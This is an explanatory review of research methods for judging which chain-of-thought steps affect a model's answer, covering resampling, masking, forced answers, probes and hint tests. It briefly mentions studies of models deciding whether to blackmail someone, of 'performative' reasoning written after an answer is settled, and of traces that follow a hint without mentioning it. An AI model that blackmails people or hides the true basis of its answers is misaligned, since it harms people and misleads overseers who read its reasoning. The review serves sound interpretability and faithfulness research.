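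Such traces must exist for any model, at least with exact values. The value of a prefix is the average of the values after each possible next step, so at least one step leads to a value no lower than the current one. The experiment shows that a limited number of candidates is enough to find these traces in practice. Bachmann and colleagues don't recommend the method for everyday use, because it multiplies the already large amount of computation needed for a curve by the number of candidates. They also note that with unlimited candidates the search could turn into lucky guessing, since a piece that states the right answer has the highest value.

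### Giving a weaker model part of the trace

An insight might raise the value because the text contains a useful idea or because it suits the model that wrote it. To separate these explanations, the researchers gave a weaker model the beginning of a stronger model's trace to finish. This reverses the usual argument for a prover, a second model that completes the partial solutions of the model in training.

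A problem from the 1989 AIME illustrates the idea. It asks for the square root of $31 \times 30 \times 29 \times 28 + 1$. The problem becomes easy for anyone who knows that

$$n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) + 1 = (n^2 + 3n + 1)^2,$$

since $n = 28$ gives 869 at once.

In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B continued traces by Qwen3-32B, a model from the same family, and by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In another, two Qwen2.5 models continued solutions by Qwen3-235B. In both experiments, accuracy improved quickly as the weaker models received a larger share of the trace. Given as little as 20% of it, they solved problems they had previously failed. Traces from the same family helped more, but Qwen3-0.6B also benefited from GPT-OSS-20B's traces, which are rather different in style.

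The weaker model receives only text, so its improvement is good evidence that the text contains something useful. This counts against the view that a chain of thought merely gives a model more time to compute. The improvement doesn't show which sentence helped, or that the same sentence mattered to the stronger model, which might have succeeded without it.

The 20% figure also refers to different kinds of text in the two experiments. The Qwen2.5 models received parts of the summary that Qwen3-235B writes after it finishes thinking. By then it has settled on a method, so the first fifth of the summary may already point to the approach that works. Qwen3-0.6B received part of a raw trace, where the first fifth usually contains more exploration, so its result is more surprising.

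### Following every answer at once

A value curve tracks only the probability of the right answer. In September 2026, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues proposed tracking the probability of every possible answer as the trace unfolds (*Answer-Distribution Trajectories*). They used 16 open models on four problem sets: two of grade-school arithmetic, one of competition algebra and one of science questions. For each trace, they sampled 16 rollouts after every 16 tokens.

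Some earlier work reduced the distribution of answers to its entropy, which is low when nearly all rollouts agree and high when they are spread over many answers. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that GSM8K traces in which the entropy fell at every step were correct 93.2% of the time, compared with 81.7% for the rest. A step where the entropy does not fall is therefore only weak evidence that the final answer is wrong, since most traces with such a step still end correctly.

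Entropy doesn't show which answers the model favours. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove this with two answers, where probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same entropy as 0.1 and 0.9. With three or more answers, a value curve may not show changes in the distribution either. The table shows three possible distributions for the worked example, where the right answer is 47, forgetting the overlap gives 53, and miscounting the multiples of 15 gives 48.

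| State | 47 | 53 | 48 | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 53 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 48 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 47 |

The value is 0.40 in every row. If a trace moves from A to B, the model has accounted for the overlap but then miscounted it, and the value and entropy stay the same. If it moves from A to C, the right answer becomes the most likely answer, but its probability does not rise.

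The researchers classify traces by whether the right answer is in the lead at the start, along the way and at the end.

| When the right answer leads | If the trace ends right | If the trace ends wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Stable success | Stochastic miss |
| At the end but not the start | Rescue | Stochastic miss |
| At the start and end, but not throughout | Detour success | Stochastic miss |
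| At the start but not the end | Fragile success | Escape |
| Only along the way | Fragile success | Failed rescue |
| Never | Fragile success | Never discovered |

Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these types, which affects how one might improve them. Escapes and failed rescues suggest that the model reasoned its way out of a good position, so stopping earlier might help. A model that never discovers the answer needs a different fix. On all seven of the study's measures, traces by the same model on the same set of problems varied more than the averages of different models did.

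For the pairs of model and problem set with the highest accuracy, traces tended to include fewer candidate answers, switch between them less often and settle earlier. The pairs with the shortest traces showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers present as suited to efficiency. But that group was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the most accurate group, so the pattern may simply reflect poor performance. Its traces also averaged only 56 tokens, or about four intervals between measurements, and movement per interval will tend to be larger when there are so few intervals.

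Sixteen rollouts are also few for deciding which answer is most likely. If two answers have true probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely one will lead in about a quarter of sets of 16 rollouts and tie in another 18%. Some of the recorded switches, detours and rescues must be noise, especially where two answers are close. The models were also fairly old by September 2026, and the study capped their traces at 600 tokens, so the mix of types could differ for models that reason over thousands of tokens.

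## Steps that return after they are removed

Researchers can test whether an answer depended on a particular step by removing the step and letting the model continue. But the model may write the same content again a few lines later, so the removal seems to have changed little even if the answer depended on that content.

In the worked example about multiples of 3 and 5, the plan includes subtracting the multiples of 15. If this line is removed, the model may add 33 and 20, find that 15 is in both lists, and subtract the overlap anyway. It still reaches 47, but only because it did the subtraction.

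### Necessary steps with zero advantage

The extreme case is a step that the model is certain to write. Take the Boolean formula "(true and false) or not (false or false)". A model might work out that the first bracket is false, that the second is false, and that the formula is therefore true. If the model never makes a mistake on such formulas, the value is 1 before and after every line, so every line has an advantage of zero. Yet the answer depends on the second bracket. If the model had written that this bracket was true, the formula would have come out false. The same is true of the long multiplication that Bachmann and colleagues describe, because the model performs it reliably.

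Du and colleagues, who use a Boolean expression as their example, hold that zero is the right score. The step adds no predictive value, because anyone who knew the model would have predicted the same answer before it wrote the line. A measure of necessity would count the line as essential, because it is based on what would have happened if the model had written something substantively different. Advantage helps a reader find where an attempt could have gone another way. It would mislead someone trying to shorten traces, since deleting every step with zero advantage would delete the multiplication.

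A simple model connects the two readings. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model writes the content at this point, and $\rho$ the probability that it writes the content later if it starts with something else. Let $v_1$ be the value when the content appears somewhere and $v_0$ the value when it never does. If it makes no difference where the content appears, the step's advantage is

$$A = (1-\pi)(1-\rho)(v_1 - v_0).$$

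The content adds $v_1 - v_0$, but the advantage shrinks if the model is likely to write it now or later. Counterfactual importance compares the step only with replacements of different meaning, which removes the factor $(1-\pi)$. The factor $(1-\rho)$ remains because the model can still produce the idea later.

### Resampling until the content stays away

*Thought Branches*, released in October 2025 by a team that includes the lead authors of the thought-anchors study, introduced a way to remove the second factor. The researchers first tried it on scenarios in which a model decides whether to blackmail someone. It works as follows:

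1. Cut the trace just before the target sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, count one return, cut the text just before that sentence, and resample from there.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a set number of attempts.

The number of returns is the sentence's resilience. The researchers then measure the effect of full absence, using only rollouts in which a sentence of different meaning replaces the target and nothing similar appears later. If $P_{\text{absent}}$ is the distribution of final answers in those rollouts and $P_{\text{after}}$ is the distribution with the sentence in place, the effect is

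$$D(P_{\text{absent}} \,\|\, P_{\text{after}}),$$

where $D$ is again the KL divergence.

Suppose we test the plan in the worked example. On the first attempt, the model counts the multiples of 3 and of 5, then writes that it must subtract the multiples of 15. We resample from that sentence. The model now adds 33 and 20 to get 53, then writes that it has counted some numbers twice and should subtract them. We resample from there, and this time it answers 53. Removing the idea took two resamples, so its resilience in this run is 2.

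To see the effect on the scores, suppose the model writes the plan's content immediately 20% of the time and writes it later in 37.5% of the other cases. The value is 0.75 with the content, as before, and 0.05 without it. The divergences in the table treat all wrong answers as a single outcome.

| What the plan is compared with | Value without the plan | Value with the plan | Difference | KL divergence |
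|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's usual continuations | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.27 nats |
| A different sentence in its place | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.42 nats |
| Continuations that never include its content | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.13 nats |

The difference under full absence is twice the plan's advantage, because half of the rollouts that start before the plan deal with the overlap anyway.

The method works poorly on the steps that raised the problem, those that tend to return after removal. If content returns with probability $r$ after every attempt to remove it, it returns $r/(1-r)$ times on average, which is once for a probability of 0.5 but 49 times for a probability of 0.98. With a limit of ten attempts, content that returns with probability 0.98 would survive all ten about 82% of the time. If the model always performs a certain multiplication, no sampled trace will lack it, so the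 effect of leaving it out entirely cannot be measured.

How the researchers obtain traces without the content also matters. The simplest way would be to sample many rollouts and discard those in which the content returns, but this favours rollouts that never needed it. Suppose half of the rollouts use a method in which the content returns 90% of the time, and the other half use a method that doesn't need it. Without the content, the first method succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%. Discarding leaves ten rollouts of the second kind for each one of the first, with a success rate of about 75%. Resampling from each point of return keeps equal numbers of both, with a success rate of 50%. The algorithm in *Thought Branches* restarts from the point of return, so it should largely avoid this bias.

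The test for whether a removed step has returned is a weaker part of the method because it compares sentence embeddings. The line "33 + 20 − 6 = 47" carries out the plan but doesn't resemble it, so the procedure could record the plan as absent from a trace that follows it.

### Text the model would not have written

Other experiments insert new text instead of waiting for the model to produce it. *Thought Branches* calls an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it after the same prefix, and off-policy otherwise. Off-policy text includes sentences written by a researcher, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. To get on-policy text, the researchers sample many next sentences from the model and keep those with the intended meaning, such as doubt about the current approach.

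In the decision scenarios, off-policy sentences had small and unstable effects on the outcome, while on-policy ones had larger and more consistent effects. This is probably because the text before an off-policy sentence still supports the original reasoning. A remark such as "I'm not sure about this" has little effect when nothing before it gives a reason for doubt, and the model often continued as if the remark were not there. When the model expresses doubt on its own, the earlier text usually contains a reason for it. Off-policy text may also put the model in a situation unlike its training, where small changes of wording could matter more than they should.

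The model doesn't seem to need to recognise the edit for a removed step to return. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that reasoning models detect changes to their chains of thought with only very modest accuracy and struggle to identify what has changed. The models were about as good at spotting changes to other models' traces as to their own. However, they were asked for an explicit judgement, and a model could assign a sentence a low probability without being able to report that it looks wrong.

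The results for mathematics were less clear. The researchers inserted sentences into traces for MATH problems and examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion. They sorted each immediate response into one of three categories and scored the size of the change from 0 to 5.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Change of plan | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
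| Written by hand | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% | 3.49 |
| Another model | 24.2% | 25.9% | 49.9% | 3.59 |
| Same model, different context | 22.5% | 28.9% | 48.6% | 3.54 |
| Resampled in place | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% | 3.84 |

Resampled sentences had the highest average score, but they were also the most likely to have no effect. Handwritten sentences were the most likely to have an effect and the most likely to change the plan. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context than a strategic one does. For instance, "Check whether you counted 15 twice" makes sense in any solution to the worked example. Resampled sentences may also score "no effect" more often because they fit what the model was already doing.

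The table covers only the line or two after each insertion, so it doesn't show whether the insertion changed the final answer. It also doesn't measure resilience, because the paper's mathematical experiments insert sentences but don't repeatedly remove them. The advantage of on-policy text is therefore well supported for the decision scenarios but uncertain for mathematics.

### Inserted mistakes and deleted steps

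Many older tests of whether a model uses its chain of thought insert a mistake or delete a step, then check whether the answer changes. A change means the model was using the text, but the answer can stay the same for several reasons, only one of which is that the step was irrelevant.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, developed a careful version of the inserted mistake. They shift the numbers in a step by small random amounts, cut the trace off there, and force an answer. Let $y^*$ be the answer the model gives after the full trace. They compare the probability of $y^*$ with the original step and with the altered one, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too:

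$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big).$$

The first difference tests whether the model needs the step when the earlier text supports it. The second tests whether the step can lead the model to the answer without that support. A correct check of an earlier result may score near zero on the first and high on the second.

On MATH problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps in traces by another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, the model kept most of its accuracy. This is good evidence that it didn't need those steps when the other steps were present.

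The test does not fully support the label "decorative", because forced answers do not detect steps that help only through later work. This could partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. A model may also ignore an altered number because it can recompute the correct one, and most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations.

Deletion tests that keep the later steps have a different weakness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one step at a time, gives the model the rest, and extracts an answer. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share of steps that recover the answer on their own. The overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). If removing two of six steps changes the answer and one of the six recovers it alone, the score is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28.

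If we delete the correction in step 4 of the worked example but leave "33 + 20 − 6 = 47, so the answer is 47" in step 5, the model can copy the answer without writing the correction again. A step can therefore get a low necessity score because the trace states its conclusions more than once, even if the model couldn't have reached them without that step.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found this redundancy when they altered single steps in mathematical traces. They deleted steps, replaced them with filler, paraphrased them, or substituted averages of the model's internal activity on the same step in other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected the answer.

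They therefore removed many steps together. They first discarded steps that gave away the answer on their own, and kept only the shortest opening stretch from which the model could answer correctly. Then they deleted steps one after another, undoing any deletion that broke either of two conditions. At least four of five forced answers had to be right, and the remaining text had to stay reasonably close to what the model might write. They measured the second condition, attainability, with perplexity, which is higher the more a text surprises the model. If $T$ is the shortened text, $o$ the full trace and $d$ a direct statement of the answer, all following the problem, then

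$$\text{attainability}(T) = 1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(T) - \text{PPL}(o)}{\text{PPL}(d) - \text{PPL}(o)}.$$

A text no more surprising than the full trace scores 1, and one as surprising as an immediate answer scores 0. The researchers required a score of at least 0.8. This guards only roughly against the off-policy problem, because a text with several gaps can pass.

Deleting steps in order of their measured influence on later text, lowest first, left a core of 18% to 31% of the steps in the opening stretch, depending on the model and the problem set. Deleting in random order left only slightly larger cores, of 22% to 33%. A trace may therefore contain several different cores of similar size. If two steps state the same fact, the procedure can delete whichever it tries first, and the other becomes essential. Nikankin and colleagues partly allow for this by leaving the steps deleted at this stage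 unlabelled instead of calling them unimportant.

### Masking a step while the later text stays fixed

With masking, the model generates no new text, so it can't restore the masked content. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's token probabilities changed in each later sentence of the same trace. This method is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences between them.

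The two methods agreed only loosely. Their scores for pairs of sentences had an average correlation of 0.20, and the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should dominate. In the trace about the number of bits in 66666, masking linked the decimal value in sentence 32 to the later decision to recheck it and to its confirmation. Sentence 13, the proposal to convert to decimal, had high counterfactual importance but isn't in any of the links that the paper singles out. This makes sense, because the later text uses the converted number and makes little further use of the proposal.

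In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (June 2026), Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues presented a related method called AttriCoT. They split the problem, the trace and the final answer into units, remove some units, and have the model read the remaining text. They record the average log-probability the model gives the tokens of each later unit, then fit a linear model in which each earlier unit raises or lowers this average by a fixed amount.

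In the standard version, which removes one unit at a time, this fit has a simple solution. The influence of unit $i$ on a later unit $j$ is the drop in $j$'s average log-probability when $i$ is missing:

$$\beta_{ij} = \ell(j \mid \text{all earlier units}) - \ell(j \mid \text{all earlier units except } i).$$

Suppose that removing the correction in the worked example lowers the probability of the 6 in "33 + 20 − 6" from 0.95 to 0.05, while the probabilities of the step's other 19 tokens stay the same. The average log-probability per token then drops by $\ln(0.95/0.05)/20$, or about 0.15. So losing one crucial digit can score no higher than a slight change of wording throughout the step.

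The main attraction of this method is that it takes less computation than resampling. A 5-unit problem with a 100-unit solution takes 106 readings of the text, including one of the original, and each reading gives the effects on all later units at once. The resampling experiments in the thought-anchors study needed about 14,400 rollouts for a trace of average length, and the model had to write each one token by token.

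Wei and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the top-ranked units, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measuring how far the log-probability of later units fell. On MATH500, the total fall was 10% to 17% larger for AttriCoT than for a version of the masking method that also removes sentences from the text. The test measures almost the same quantity as AttriCoT, so it favours AttriCoT over a method that compares whole probability distributions. Also removing units two at a time doubled the computation and improved the results little or not at all.

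Influence fell steeply with distance over the first few steps and then levelled off, at similar rates in all four models. Reliance on the problem statement started high, declined, and rose again in the middle to late part of the solution, possibly because the models were checking an answer against the question.

Early steps may still matter despite the steep fall. A trace that restates its results every few lines gives the model a recent copy to read, so removing the original has little effect. If ten steps each repeat the same number, removing any one of them may barely change the last line, even though the model couldn't produce that line without the number. The researchers acknowledge that using a linear model and removing only one step at a time are limitations, and both would miss this kind of redundancy.

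AttriCoT also measures something narrower than resampling does, namely how much less likely the model would be to write one exact later passage. It doesn't show what the model would write instead. Without the correction, the model might be unlikely to write "33 + 20 − 6" at that point but still recount the multiples of 15 on the next line. Only a rollout would show whether it still reached 47.

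## Outcomes that are settled before the steps are written

A step can score zero because the model would have written the same content anyway. In some traces nearly every step scores zero for this reason, and the value starts high and stays high whatever the model writes. Rollouts alone can't show whether such a trace is a formality, written after the model already had its answer, because each rollout gives the model a fresh chance to work the answer out.

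### Six shapes of a value curve

Du and colleagues sorted the value curves of whole responses into six patterns. A value again counts as high only if its estimate from 50 rollouts is at least 0.64.

| Pattern | Value at the start | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | High | High at every step |
| Dip and recover | High | Drops out of the high range, but ends high |
| Gradual climb | Not high | Ends high, and no single step covers half of the climb |
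| Sudden climb | Not high | Ends high, and one step covers at least half of the climb |
| Reached high but ends low | Either | High at some step, but not at the end |
| Never high | Not high | High at no step |

When Qwen3-1.7B could think at length before answering, the share of responses with high value throughout rose from 24% to 61%. With thinking off, the share rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest, the 8-billion-parameter model. In both comparisons, nearly all the increase came from responses that would otherwise have been "never high". Du and colleagues conclude that thinking and scale help because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", rather than because more responses recover along the way.

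The thinking results cover only AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K, and they exclude traces with more than 600 steps, about 19% of the total. The model probably struggled more in those long traces. But even if none of them had high value throughout, the share of all traces that did would still be about 49%, twice the share without thinking.

Noise probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. If the true value stayed at 0.7 for 30 steps, at least one estimate would fall below 0.64 about 99% of the time, which would put the response in another category. Thinking traces have many more steps, so noise is more likely to move them out of the category.

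A curve that rises from 0.65 to 1.00 still counts as "high throughout", even if the whole 0.35 increase comes from one step.

For wrong responses, the researchers tracked the probability of the wrong answer that the model eventually gave.

| Route to the wrong answer | Thinking off, three model sizes | Thinking on, 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 1–3% | 12.4% |
| Gradual climb | 39–46% | 59% |
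| Sudden climb | 48–56% | 24% |

Models therefore rarely had a high probability of giving a particular wrong answer from the start. The exceptions matter in practice because in these cases the model gives the wrong answer in most attempts, so a majority vote would usually return it too. The finer division of thinking traces may explain part of the shift from sudden to gradual climbs.

### What a high starting value measures

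The value before the first step is the model's accuracy on the problem. If thinking raises that accuracy from 0.2 to 0.9, every response to the problem will start at 0.9, whether the model recognises the answer at once or needs 300 steps to find it. The growth of the "high throughout" group therefore largely reflects the rise in accuracy.

The result shows that the gains in average accuracy came mainly from problems that the model now solves reliably. If they had come from many problems going from 0.1 to 0.4, there would have been more climbs.

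The curves are weaker evidence about recoveries. Suppose a model always miscounts the multiples of 15 in the worked example and always corrects itself on the next line. Every rollout that starts just after the mistake will include the correction, so the value stays at 1 and the response counts as high throughout. A model that has learned to check its work could make and fix many mistakes without any drop in its value curve. Thinking may therefore help partly through recoveries that this method can't detect.

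To find out whether the answer was available from the start, researchers have to keep the model from doing new reasoning. They can do this by making it answer immediately. Comparing these forced answers with rollouts distinguishes cases that look alike on a value curve.

| Value at the start | Forced answer at the start | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Usually right | The model can answer without writing the steps |
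| High | Usually wrong | The model needs the written work and does it reliably |
| Low | Usually wrong | Success depends on how the work goes |
| Low | Usually right | Reasoning tends to lead the model away from a right answer |

A long multiplication that the model performs reliably belongs in the second row, and many of the competition problems that Du and colleagues used probably do too. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how well 14 models do without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about three minutes. AIME gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. A model with 1.7 billion parameters is therefore unlikely to solve many AIME problems before it starts writing, unless it remembers the answers from its training data.

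Larger models can benefit from extra text even when it has nothing to do with the problem. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when filler text, such as a string of numbers, came before the answer. A step can therefore help for reasons other than its content.

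### Reasoning Theater

The most direct evidence of answers that come before the reasoning is from general knowledge and science questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from part of its trace:

- A probe, which is a small classifier, reads the model's internal activity.
- A forced answer makes the model choose at once.
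- A monitor, which is another language model, reads the text so far and picks the answer that it favours, or none if the text doesn't favour any.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. It averages the model's internal activity just before the reasoning begins, separately for questions whose final answer is "yes" and those whose final answer is "no", then checks which average is closer to the activity on a new question. Boppana and colleagues needed a more elaborate probe, which combines activity from many positions in the trace. It predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers with an average accuracy of 88%, while a probe that read one position at a time reached 32%, barely above chance.

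A powerful probe might work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. To rule this out, the researchers trained one on random labels and found that it stayed near chance. This is a weak check, since no probe could learn anything useful from random labels. Forced answers are better evidence because they require no extra training.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as though it were still deciding. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, and on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers were accurate almost from the first step, well before the monitor could predict the final answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

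Each method's slope is how much its accuracy rose along the trace. The table shows the average difference in slope between the monitor and the other two methods. A figure near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer became available.

| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
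| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

In 215 of 522 MMLU traces by DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident at the start and never fell below that level. These traces contained 0.020 reversals, doubts or sudden realisations per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Expressions of doubt therefore seem to carry some information about the model's state, but individual expressions didn't reliably occur close to changes in the probe's confidence.

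When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, the model kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% kept the same share of accuracy and halved the tokens. Even on questions where the reasoning looked genuine, the model wrote much of it after the answer was fairly secure.

"Performative" is still a strong word for this. The monitor was told not to name an answer until the text favoured one, so a model that examines every option before drawing a conclusion will always be ahead of the monitor. Examining the options can also change the outcome. On one question about Python, the probe's confidence reached 90% for an answer that was right for Python 2. The trace would have looked like an idle check until it identified the question as one about Python 3 and the model switched its answer.

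The study also partly supports Du and colleagues' interpretation of the effect of model size. Among the smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe started near chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and did better for larger ones. Larger models seem to have more answers settled in advance, at least on questions that mostly test recall.

### Early answers in mathematics

The signs of an early answer are weaker in mathematics. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on 12 tasks, including multiple-choice versions of GSM8K, MATH and AIME. On almost all tasks, the best early probe for Qwen3-32B was less accurate than the model was when it answered without reasoning. They describe the early signal as a coarse gist, not the result of a plan the model has already carried out.

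The clearest example is a task where the model must decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times. The probe stayed at about 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. If a model always counts correctly, its value is 1 from the start, even though it has no answer until it finishes counting.

Xu and colleagues also let the model skip its reasoning when the probe was very confident after the first five tokens. It skipped 16.2% of commonsense questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. The average over all 12 tasks was 2.8%, so the model skipped at most about 4% of the questions in any of the mathematics sets.

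A forced answer that is right at the start may be wrong later. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, took forced answers at many points in 231 traces where versions of a 7-billion-parameter model added two numbers of four or six digits. Many forced answers were right before any reasoning, but accuracy fell sharply after the first few lines and recovered only near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of the traces had reached a point after which every forced answer was right, whichever version wrote the trace or gave the answer.

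The model may not have lost the answer in between. Dalton suggests that a half-finished calculation makes the model more likely to give one of that calculation's partial results. Forced answers can therefore underestimate what the model could still work out, while a high value can overestimate what it already has. Dalton concludes that finding an answer in a model early doesn't show that the model has settled on it, and presents this as a qualification of *Reasoning Theater*.

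Another of Dalton's experiments shows that written steps can override an answer the model could give without them. Two versions of the model answered ten problems correctly when they received no reasoning. Dalton then gave them a complete trace for each problem that ended in a wrong answer. One version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the other on seven, though they may simply have copied the result from the end of the trace.

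On harder problems, a few steps can have a large effect on the forced answer. When Zhao and colleagues applied their altered-number test to a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME traces, 2.3% of the steps scored above 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale of how much the answer depended on them.

### A hint that stays in the prompt

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A correct answer does not guarantee faithfulness. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that even on grade-school problems, models can reach the correct answer through an invalid trace. A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. Two studies combined such hints with rollouts, but neither tested mathematical reasoning.

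Du and colleagues chose 100 online posts in which the author asked whether they had behaved badly and readers strongly agreed that they had. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, judged each post once as written and once with an added sentence saying that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. The researchers then sampled 50 rollouts after every sentence of the model's reasoning.

The cue reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, and raised the share that agreed with the expert from 37% to 95%. The number of consequential steps fell even on posts where the model had already agreed with the expert.

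The usual test could easily miss this. In one printed example, the model argues back and forth, cites the expert near the end and adopts the expert's view. The value was close to 1 from the start, and no step changed it much, including the one that cites the expert. The response would still pass as faithful because it mentions the cue.

The result is good evidence that the cue largely fixed the answer in advance, but it doesn't show that the answer was independent of the model's reasoning. Once a value is above 0.9, no step can raise it by more than 0.1, so a higher starting value is enough to remove most consequential steps. The model might still have needed to write some argument for the expert's view before adopting it, even if any of several arguments would have worked equally well. Forcing the model to answer before it reasons would help distinguish these possibilities.

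### A hint that the researchers take away

*Thought Branches* tests whether the text of a chain of thought itself carries a hint's influence. The researchers gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with a remark that a professor favoured one wrong answer. They found 40 questions where the remark raised the share of responses with that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they selected a trace that reached the professor's answer without mentioning the professor.

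They then moved the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this, adding one sentence each time. As the transplanted text grew longer, the model chose the professor's answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

Since the new prompt contained no hint, any change in the answers must have come from the transplanted sentences. So the written steps did lead the model towards the answer, although they omitted the reason for their bias. The researchers call this nudged reasoning and suggest that the hint slightly biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In their full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

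Some of the rise comes from how the researchers chose the traces. All of them ended in the professor's answer, so their later sentences were bound to favour it. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably show a rise too, and comparing the two sets would show how much of the slant comes from the hint. The gradual shape of the rise is more informative, as is the fact that a model without the hint didn't immediately reject the borrowed reasoning.

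The written steps hardly affected the answer in the cue test, but they did affect it in the transplant test. The two tests used different models and tasks, and they also handled the hint differently during the rollouts. Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt, where it could influence every new continuation. A sentence that favours the expert then adds little, because the model would probably have written something similar without it. Once the hint is removed, the same kind of sentence may be all that points the model to the expert's answer. A trace could therefore have almost no steps that affect the answer under its original prompt, yet still change the answer when researchers move it to another prompt.

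## Whether readers and judges can spot the steps that mattered

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so it would be useful if a reader could tell from the text alone which steps mattered. The two similar doubts from the geometry trace discussed earlier show why this is hard. At step 220 the model writes, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." At step 305 it writes, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." Du and colleagues found that only step 305 made a difference, raising the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, because it led the model to find a sign error in the position of one point.

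With 50 rollouts on each side, a rise of that size is more than five standard errors, so it isn't noise. Step 305 names a particular point, which might lead a reader to prefer it, but a specific doubt can still be unproductive.

In September 2026, Du and colleagues tested how well language models can find the steps that mattered by reading. They took 30 problems from each of six sets, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to AIME. Three Qwen3 models with thinking mode off each wrote ten responses per problem, for 1,800 responses per model. The researchers then sampled 50 rollouts at every step and counted how many reached the response's own final answer, so the scores are self-advantages.

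### Pooling neighbouring steps

Fifty rollouts per prefix are too few to detect a change of 0.1 at a single step. But if the value is flat for 25 prefixes before a jump and for 25 after it, pooling the rollouts gives 1,250 on each side and reduces the standard error of the difference from 0.10 to 0.02.

Changepoint detection looks for these flat stretches. Suppose that $K$ of the $N$ rollouts in a stretch reach the answer, and let $\hat{p} = K/N$. The cost of treating the stretch as flat is

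$$C = -\big[K \ln \hat{p} + (N-K)\ln(1-\hat{p})\big].$$

Each stretch gets a score, which is lower when a single success rate fits the stretch well. Splitting a stretch never raises the total score, so the method adds a fixed penalty for every boundary and chooses the division with the lowest total.

Suppose the success rate is 50% over ten prefixes and 70% over the next ten. Treating all 20 as one stretch gives a score of 673.0, and splitting them after the tenth prefix lowers it to 652.0. This reduction of 21.0 is well above the penalty of 6 that Du and colleagues used for most of their data, so the method would place a boundary there. With only one prefix on each side, the same change in success rate would lower the score by just 2.1, so the method would not place a boundary. The researchers set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated traces with a constant value would receive a boundary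 by mistake.

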